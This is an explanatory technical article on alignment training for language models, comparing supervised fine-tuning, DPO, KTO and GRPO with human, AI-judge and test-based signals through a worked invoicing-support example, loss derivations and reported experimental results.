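# Choosing an alignment training method: data needs, compute cost and what each method counts as good

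## The five kinds of training signal and what each record contains

Alignment training changes a language model's behaviour after pre-training so that it responds to requests in the way its developers want. Pre-training, the first and largest round of training, teaches the model only to continue text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large collection of writing. A pre-trained model makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Llama 3.1 405B continued the opening of a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the name George W. Bush, followed by scraps of unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, an aligned model from the same family, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

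Developers align models using five kinds of training signal: example answers, comparisons between two answers, approve-or-reject marks on single answers, judgments from another AI model, and automatic checks of correctness. These signals differ in what they cost to collect and train on, and in how they define a good answer.

For example, an imaginary company that sells invoicing software might want to adapt a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to answer customers' questions about their bills and repair the small programs that customers write to process invoices.

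### One record of each kind

An example-answer record contains a request and a reply for the model to imitate. For example, a customer writes, "I was charged twice in March. How do I get one payment back?" A support employee writes the reply that the company would like to send, "Open Billing, select the second payment and choose Refund. The money arrives within five working days." Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the reply token by token. OpenAI's InstructGPT established SFT in 2022 as the first step of the standard alignment recipe. The examples can come mainly from people, as InstructGPT's did, or mainly from other language models, as Tülu 3's did.

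For a preference pair, the company draws two replies to the same question from its own model. One tells the customer to ring the bank, and the other gives the refund steps. An employee marks the refund steps as better, and the record keeps the question, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, print a real pair from the public dataset PRISM. Asked who is president of South Africa, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. Liu, Shi and Sun add that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Annotators may grade the difference on a five-point or eight-point scale, but Lambert reports that training usually uses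 only which answer was preferred. Learning from such choices goes back to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained game-playing programs on people's preferences between clips of play. Applied to language models, the approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A thumbs-up record contains less information. A customer reads one reply in the help window and clicks the thumbs-up, and the company stores the question, the reply and the label "true". The customer saw no alternative, so the label doesn't show whether a better reply was available. It may also reflect more than the text. Lambert mentions that users can think a model is less intelligent when it replies too fast.

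An AI judge also needs a written instruction. The company's might be "Prefer the reply that gives the customer a next step and promises nothing outside the refund policy." A second language model receives this instruction, the question and the two replies, labelled A and B, and returns "B". Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this use of AI feedback (RLAIF) in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI, with a list of written principles as the instruction. Early versions compared the judge model's probabilities for the tokens "A" and "B"; current judges more often write out their reasoning first. A judge can also score a single answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. In an example that Lambert reproduces, the prompt is a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, and the rubric contains both hard rules (exactly five, each from a different culture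 and period) and looser principles such as clear organisation.

The company should keep the instruction and the judge's version with every verdict. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) argues that the two together specify what the model learns, and that changing either therefore calls for new validation.

The last kind of record contains no answer at all. A customer's program should add up some invoices and take off a percentage discount, but it subtracts the percentage as if it were an amount of money:

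```python
def total_due(amounts, discount):
    return sum(amounts) - discount

# tests
assert total_due([100, 50], 10) == 135
assert total_due([], 10) == 0
```

The record contains the faulty code, the two tests and the request to repair the function. During training, the model proposes a repair, a computer runs the tests, and the result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lambert and his co-workers coined the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this kind of training in their 2024 work on Tülu 3.

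Somebody still has to produce the tests, and a model that writes its own will get some wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, examined a dataset that a 15-billion-parameter coding model had built from its own programs and tests, and a much larger model judged only 48% of the answers correct. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, also had a model write tests, but kept a test only if a known correct solution passed it, it called the function in question, and its result depended on the function's return value.

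### The terms that training methods share

All the methods treat the language model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the answers it might give to a prompt. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training moves probability from some answers to others. An answer sampled from the current policy during training is a rollout.

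A reward is a number given to an answer, with better answers getting higher numbers. The tests on the discount function supply one directly. Nobody can write such a test for a tactful reply about a refund, so RLHF uses a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to score any answer. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, developers often build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train it to score chosen answers above rejected ones.

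A reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint may find answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before the current training stage, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

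Suppose only two replies are possible, the refund steps and the advice to ring the bank, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If training raises the probability of the refund steps to 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The divergence is zero when both models give the same probabilities. In RLHF the developer chooses a weight for this penalty, and a larger weight keeps the policy closer to its starting point but limits how far it can change to increase reward.

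Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while on-policy training uses fresh rollouts from the model as it changes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates where the answers came from from whether the dataset is still growing. A fixed dataset can contain the model's own answers. Nechnech and colleagues, for example, sampled eight candidate programs per problem from the model they meant to train, labelled them, and then trained offline on a stored selection. Lambert notes that people who work on preference data commonly call this "on-policy" as well, so readers have to check which meaning applies in a given comparison.

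A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the finished model's answer to a reference answer. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites a summarisation test judged by GPT-4, in which one training method reached a win rate of about 61% and another 57%. The wording of the judge's prompt affected the figures, which is a reason to be careful with gaps of that size.

### Who judges, and which rule uses the judgement

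Choosing a training method involves two decisions. One is the source of the judgement, which may be a person, an AI model or an automatic check. The other is the training rule, the procedure that turns judgements into changes in the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) similarly breaks each method down into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm. Overviews of the field usually list methods without separating these decisions. *WildTrace* (2026), for instance, names SFT, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning as the three main paradigms. Longer lists add thumbs-up training, AI feedback and verifiable rewards.

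SFT is one such rule, and three others matter here. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues in May 2023, takes preference pairs and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline. It needs no separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues in 2024, takes unpaired labels, such as the thumbs-up, and raises or lowers the probability of each answer to match its label. It is named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses.

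*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts for one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If three of eight repairs to the discount function pass the tests, the average is 0.375, and training makes those three more likely and the other five less likely. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) contrasts GRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, which needs an additional network to estimate the expected reward.

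Any of the three sources can feed any of the four rules. For the invoicing company, the combinations look like this:

| Source of the judgement | SFT | DPO | KTO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | An employee writes the reply | An employee picks the better of two replies | A customer clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A reward model, trained on employees' choices, scores each rollout |
| AI model | A model revises a reply to fit written principles, and the final version becomes the example | A judge picks the better of two replies | A judge marks a single reply as good or bad | A judge scores each rollout against a rubric |
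| Automatic check | The company keeps only the repairs that pass the tests and trains on those | A passing repair forms a pair with a failing one | A pass counts as good, a failure as bad | The tests run on every rollout |

Researchers have tried many of these cells, sometimes several in one study. *DSTC* used the same test results for both DPO and KTO. For each instruction, the model wrote several programs and several tests, and the researchers ran every program against every test. The chosen answer was the program that passed the most tests. To pick the rejected answer, the researchers excluded tests that every program passed and found the remaining test that the most programs passed. They then took the weakest program that failed it. DPO received the two answers as a pair, while KTO received them separately, with the chosen answer labeled 1 and the rejected answer labeled 0. When there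 was no suitable rejected answer, KTO could still use the chosen one, but DPO had to skip the instruction. Both DPO and KTO improved coding accuracy.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) similarly used human-written texts both as the targets for SFT and as the chosen answers for DPO, with model-written texts as the rejected ones. Each DPO pair has the same format as the employee's comparison of two replies, but the human text is marked as chosen because it is assumed to be better, not because anyone compared the two.

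A record's format limits which training methods can use it. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the documentation for the TRL training library, lists the format each method requires: a prompt with a completion for SFT, pairs for DPO, single labels or pairs for KTO, and bare prompts for GRPO. The documentation provides conversions from pairs to single labels, example answers and bare prompts. It provides none from single labels to pairs, because a record with a single label contains only one answer.

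Splitting a pair also changes its meaning slightly. Both answers may be correct, or both wrong, but the split labels only the loser as bad. The program with its tests is the company's most adaptable record, because an engineer can run any new repair against the tests to get an example, a pair, a label or a reward.

### What the company has to trade

The choice of a cell in the grid comes down to three quantities.

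The first is data, which covers how many records the company needs, who can produce them, and what they cost. Thumbs-up clicks from a help window can be used for KTO as they are, but they are of little use for DPO. The customers' faulty programs arrive without tests, so someone must add tests before automatic checking is possible.

Compute, the amount of calculation that training takes, depends more on the rule than on the source. SFT, DPO and KTO can train on stored records, while GRPO has to generate a group of new answers for every prompt and have each one scored before it can update the policy.

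Fit, the match between the signal and what the company wants, is the hardest property to measure. A customer may click thumbs-up on a reply that promises a refund the company will never pay. A repair that returns 135 for the list in the first test and 0 for everything else would pass both tests but be useless. Training a model to copy good examples doesn't guarantee fit either. In the essay-feedback task of *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, 41.5% of the SFT model's comments contained a question, compared with 27% of the human comments it had learned from.

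Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Less noisy labels can therefore still push a model consistently in the wrong direction. Nechnech and colleagues saw something similar with code. They trained models with a version of KTO that used test results for both whole programs and individual functions, then replaced the function-level results with an AI judge's labels. The judge agreed moderately well with the tests but reported too many failures, and the models trained with its labels performed worse.

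## What counts as good when a model learns from examples, comparisons and approvals

Training lowers a number called the loss, which a program computes from the stored records and the model's probabilities. The loss formula determines which changes count as improvements, so it implicitly defines a good answer. In the formulas below, θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the frozen reference model. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and all logarithms are natural.

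### Examples: good is what the demonstrator wrote

The SFT loss for a dataset $D$ of prompts $x$ and example answers $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The right token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

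Every token has the same weight in the sum. The support employee's example reply ends "The money arrives within five working days", and "five" counts as much as "The". If refunds take ten days, training teaches the wrong number as firmly as the rest of the sentence.

The formula also has no term for bad answers. Advice to ring the bank becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to 1, and a good paraphrase of the refund steps can become less likely for the same reason. Lambert describes SFT as updating the model token by token towards particular text, whereas preference training works on whole responses and shows the model what to avoid.

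A model trained on examples learns to match the people who wrote them, including their mistakes. If four in ten employees quote an outdated refund period, a model that fits their examples perfectly will quote it about 40% of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about text written by people in general. A model should recognise a misconception that half the population believes, but it should not repeat it in half of its answers. Likewise, a coding assistant needs to recognise common programming mistakes but write code like the few programmers who avoid them.

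*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT to behaviour cloning, an older method in which a program copies an expert's actions. Both suffer from distribution shift. An SFT model learns to predict each token from text that an expert wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. An early mistake can therefore lead to a situation that no example covers, where the model makes further mistakes.

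Jiang and colleagues also show that SFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. For a training example with answer $y_i$, the gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters) is the same as if each sampled answer $y$ earned

$$\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y = y_i\}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The numerator is 1 if the sampled answer matches the example exactly and 0 otherwise. The denominator makes the reward larger for answers to which the model gives a low probability. The reward is 10 for an example with a probability of one in ten, and 1,000 for one with a probability of one in a thousand. SFT therefore pushes the model most strongly towards the examples least like its own writing, and an example can be unlikely because it is unusually good or because it is wrong. One modification that Jiang and colleagues describe, DFT, reduces this effect by multiplying each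 token's loss by the probability that the model gave the token. Another, Token Cleaning, estimates how much each token contributes to the model's updates and drops the uninformative ones.

Some qualities are hard to demonstrate. The statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun lists safety, politeness, tone and creativity as properties with no single correct response.

### Comparisons: good is a higher place on a shared scale

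Learning from preference pairs requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Each answer has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

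The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the refund steps have a reward of 2 and the advice to ring the bank has a reward of 1, annotators choose the refund steps with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73%. When the rewards are equal, annotators are equally likely to choose either answer.

In RLHF, the developer fits a reward model $r_\phi$, with its own parameters φ, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

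$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 12 and 11 predict the same choices as rewards of 2 and 1, so we can't tell from the comparisons whether both replies were excellent or both were poor. We also can't tell whether a refund reply is better than a reply to another customer's question about tax. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy.

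Using a single scale limits which preferences the formula can represent. If annotators prefer reply A to reply B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It cannot represent a group that mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also has no term for the annotator, so if one annotator likes short replies and another likes thorough ones, it treats their choices as noisy readings of the same quantity.

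#### From the reward to the best policy

Given a reward, RLHF maximises it minus the KL penalty, which has weight β. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

This problem has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to derive. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so both parts fit inside one average. Dividing by −β then turns the maximum into a minimum:

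$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by the total $Z(x)$, so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

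Substituting this definition turns the expression to be minimised into

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)$$

The policy π doesn't appear in $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the minimum comes when π equals π\*. The best policy is the reference model with every answer reweighted according to its reward. For two answers, this means

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} \times e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

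A reward higher by 1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

#### Removing the reward model

The solution is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. RLHF approaches the best policy by sampling answers and adjusting the model many times. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy that is best for it:

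$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \beta\log Z(x)$$

Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both carry the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. For answers to two different prompts it would not, which is why DPO needs pairs that share a prompt. Replacing π\* with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

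$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with a different expression in place of the reward. That expression uses the implied reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability, the substitution loses no generality because every class of equivalent reward functions has a corresponding implied reward.

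DPO's loss falls as the gap in implied reward between the chosen and rejected replies widens, which can happen even when both replies become less likely. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implied rewards are zero and the loss for each pair is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the paper's default, the difference in implied reward is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. The loss would be the same if the chosen reply had become half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely.

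The gradient weights each pair by σ(implied reward of the rejected answer − implied reward of the chosen answer). Pairs the policy already ranks correctly get a small weight, and pairs it ranks incorrectly get a large one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

### How a narrow majority can lose

The Bradley–Terry model converts the size of a majority into a difference in reward. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, the fitted difference is $\log(p/(1-p))$. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, use this to work out where DPO ends up when annotators contradict each other about the same two answers:

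$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \times \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}$$

Suppose 55% of the company's annotators prefer a short refund reply and 45% prefer a long one. With β at 0.1, training on these votes multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the short reply by (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4. If the reference model was 8 times as likely to give the long reply, the trained model is still more likely to give it, but only by about 52% to 48%. A larger majority for the short reply would easily reverse the same 8-to-1 odds.

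| Share preferring the short reply | Factor at β = 0.1 | Factor at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 70% | about 4,800 | 5.4 |

Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.5 for summarisation. At that setting, even a 70% majority would not overturn the reference model's 8-to-1 preference. β determines how much weight the reference model's preferences get relative to the comparison data.

RLHF has the same optimum as DPO if its reward model fits the same votes perfectly, so this effect isn't specific to DPO. It is sometimes wanted, because the developer included the penalty to keep weak evidence from changing the model much. "Good" in these methods is therefore a compromise between what annotators preferred and what the reference model was already likely to write.

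If every annotator agrees, $p$ is 1 and the factor has no upper limit. The DPO loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's relative probability shrinks towards zero, and how far that probability falls depends on the length of training and the step size.

### Approvals: good is measured against what the model usually produces

A thumbs-up comes with no rejected answer whose score can be subtracted, so KTO needs another baseline. Ethayarajh and colleagues took one from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people judge an outcome $z$ by its difference $d = z - z_0$ from a reference point $z_0$. The value is $d^{\alpha}$ for a gain and $-\lambda\,|d|^{\alpha}$ for a loss.

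In experiments with monetary gambles, the median α was 0.88, meaning each additional dollar mattered a little less than the one before. The median λ was 2.25, so a loss weighed more than twice as much as an equal gain.

KTO keeps the reference point and the idea that sensitivity fades with distance from it. It replaces the powers with the logistic function, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The loss is

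$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad z_0 = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

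The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ apply to desirable and undesirable answers, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two matches the label. The $\lambda_y$ term only keeps the loss from going below zero. The reward $r_\theta$ measures how much training has raised the answer's probability. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r_\theta$ over the policy's own answers.

A refund reply that a customer approved has a value of σ(1), or 0.73, if its $r_\theta$ is 12, the policy's average is 2, β is 0.1 and $\lambda_D$ is 1. If training had also raised the policy's average to 12, the value would be σ(0), or 0.5, the same as before training, so raising $r_\theta$ for all replies together achieves nothing. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn exactly what made the reply desirable.

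#### Estimating the reference point

Calculating $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO instead uses the other records in the same small batch. It matches each prompt with the answer to the next prompt, so that a question about a double charge might get a reply about changing an email address, and averages the log ratios over these $m$ mismatched pairs:

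$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{j}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{j}\mid x_i)}\Big), \qquad j = (i \bmod m) + 1$$

KTO estimates its baseline from prompts paired with other prompts' answers, so each small batch must contain at least two records. The correctly matched answers would make a poor baseline because people have often picked them out as particularly good or bad. The KTO paper acknowledges that the estimate is biased, and each training update treats it as a fixed number. When KTO follows SFT on the same desirable answers, the estimate quickly approaches zero and the developer can leave it out. In the paper's test, leaving it out lowered scores by about four percentage points on each of two reasoning benchmarks.

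#### Unequal numbers of good and bad labels

Help-window feedback rarely divides evenly. For $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable records, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

If the company has 2,000 thumbs-up and 500 thumbs-down, it could leave $\lambda_D$ at 1 and set $\lambda_U$ somewhere between 2.7 and 4. This range came from experiments rather than theory, and the best value varied between datasets. The range favours good answers because most benchmarks reward producing them. When avoiding harm matters more, as in preventing toxic replies, the paper suggests emphasising the bad answers instead.

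Thumbs-up clicks alone don't offer much. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained KTO on desirable answers only, the results were similar to those of SFT.

### What the KTO experiments found

The largest set of experiments covered four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The researchers trained them all on the same mixture of three public preference datasets, splitting each pair into one desirable and one undesirable answer for KTO. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the answers that SFT would have used as targets.

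When models went through SFT first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. On the two larger Llama models, KTO worked roughly as well without SFT as with it. Models trained with DPO but without SFT wrote much longer answers and sometimes invented whole conversations. In these tests, none of the preference methods improved much on SFT alone for models of up to 7 billion parameters, which is the size of the company's model.

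KTO might still benefit from the paired structure of the data after the pairs are split, so Ethayarajh and colleagues ran two tests. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama, they randomly discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers, leaving as few as one for every ten undesirable ones, and adjusted the weights to compensate. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs. They also trained Mistral-7B on the OpenAssistant dataset with only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. KTO again had a higher win rate than DPO.

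The size of that advantage depends on the judge. With all the answers included, GPT-4 gave KTO a win rate of 65.2% and DPO 60.0%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Human judges gave them 72.9% and 62.1%, based on 214 comparisons for each method, and that difference was significant. GPT-4 judged the one-answer experiment, so that experiment is better evidence that KTO can work without pairs than that it beats DPO.

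The most striking result came from Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model, trained for one pass over the UltraFeedback dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues report the following scores, in per cent.

| Test | SFT | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
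| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO in mathematics, almost the same in programming, and about five points lower on the multilingual questions. KTO's inventors ran these comparisons, but their choice of learning rate is unlikely to have favoured KTO, because they used DPO's default for both methods and KTO usually works best with a rate two to ten times higher.

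#### The examples that KTO neglects

The KTO paper warns that the method can give some examples almost no weight. An example's influence on training is proportional to $\sigma(\beta z)(1-\sigma(\beta z))$, where $z$ is its reward minus the reference point. This influence is largest when $z$ is zero and shrinks in both directions. A reply that a customer approved therefore has almost no effect if the policy now assigns it an extremely low probability.

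KTO gives little weight to examples the model gets badly wrong, whereas DPO gives them a lot. When $\beta z$ is −5 for an approved reply, KTO's weight is about 0.007. When a model trained with DPO ranks a pair wrongly by the same amount, the weight is about 0.99. If the label is a mistake, because the customer clicked the wrong button, KTO's low weight is appropriate. But if the reply correctly handles a rare billing problem, the model may never learn it. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes over the data as a remedy. They expect DPO to work better when preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to work better when they contain a lot of both.

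### The same divided vote under each rule

The 55 to 45 vote on short and long replies shows how differently the methods define "good". Suppose these are the only two replies and the reference model considers them equally likely. SFT on demonstrations in those proportions would, at its optimum, produce the short reply 55% of the time. DPO with β at 0.1 would produce it 88% of the time. For KTO with equal weights, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that each update raises the relative likelihood of the majority's choice, however small the majority, so continued training moves the policy towards always giving the short reply.

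KTO avoids the case in which DPO's optimum still favours the minority's answer, but KTO's own optimum never produces that answer. The KTO paper acknowledges that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, such as that of Rawls, who judges an arrangement by how it treats the people who are worst off.

### When annotators disagree for good reasons

The majority of annotators may also be answering a different question from the minority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the record. This includes the annotator's identity, their mood and the instruction they were following.

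One example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from wealthier families and prefer other content, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who needed the information.

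Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when they see the information and 20% gain 10 units. Showing it gives users an average benefit of 1.2 units (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But comparisons count each user's preference equally, however much is at stake, so showing the information loses 80 to 20 and the Bradley–Terry model gives it the lower reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this is a general property of the method. Given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count, a long-established voting rule. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible answers, the count of answer $a$ is

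$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a \succ b)$$

The Borda count of an answer $a$ is the average probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $a$ to another answer. Ranking answers by Borda count can give a different order from ranking them by average benefit, and in general no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Voters under a Borda count may also have a reason to misstate their preferences, and annotators who want to influence a model have the same incentive.

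The proof also shows that the standard method does rank answers by average benefit when disagreement is only random error with the same distribution for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, because it would let a small group with extreme preferences dominate.

#### Is the disagreement real?

Whether the objection matters in practice depends on how much disagreement reflects stable differences between people. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can come from ambiguous wording or from different values, and that several answers to one prompt may all be acceptable. It cites PRISM, in which the preferences of 1,500 participants from 75 countries varied by person and context.

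*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that some annotators have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. If so, a developer who treats every disagreement as a clash of values will be modelling noise. In the paper's data on harmful content, a measure of annotators' inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with the average harm rating, so more inconsistency went with lower ratings. This is a bias as well as a loss of precision. Aggregated ratings were also unstable when only a few annotators rated each item, as is common in practice.

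These two diagnoses call for different treatment of the same records. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and uses the estimates in training. It reports better alignment and robustness. In the college example, these estimates could wrongly mark down the low-income students because they consistently disagree with everyone else. The company could check for this by showing some employees the same pair twice, a few weeks apart. An employee who changes their choice is adding noise, but two employees who each repeat opposite choices really do disagree.

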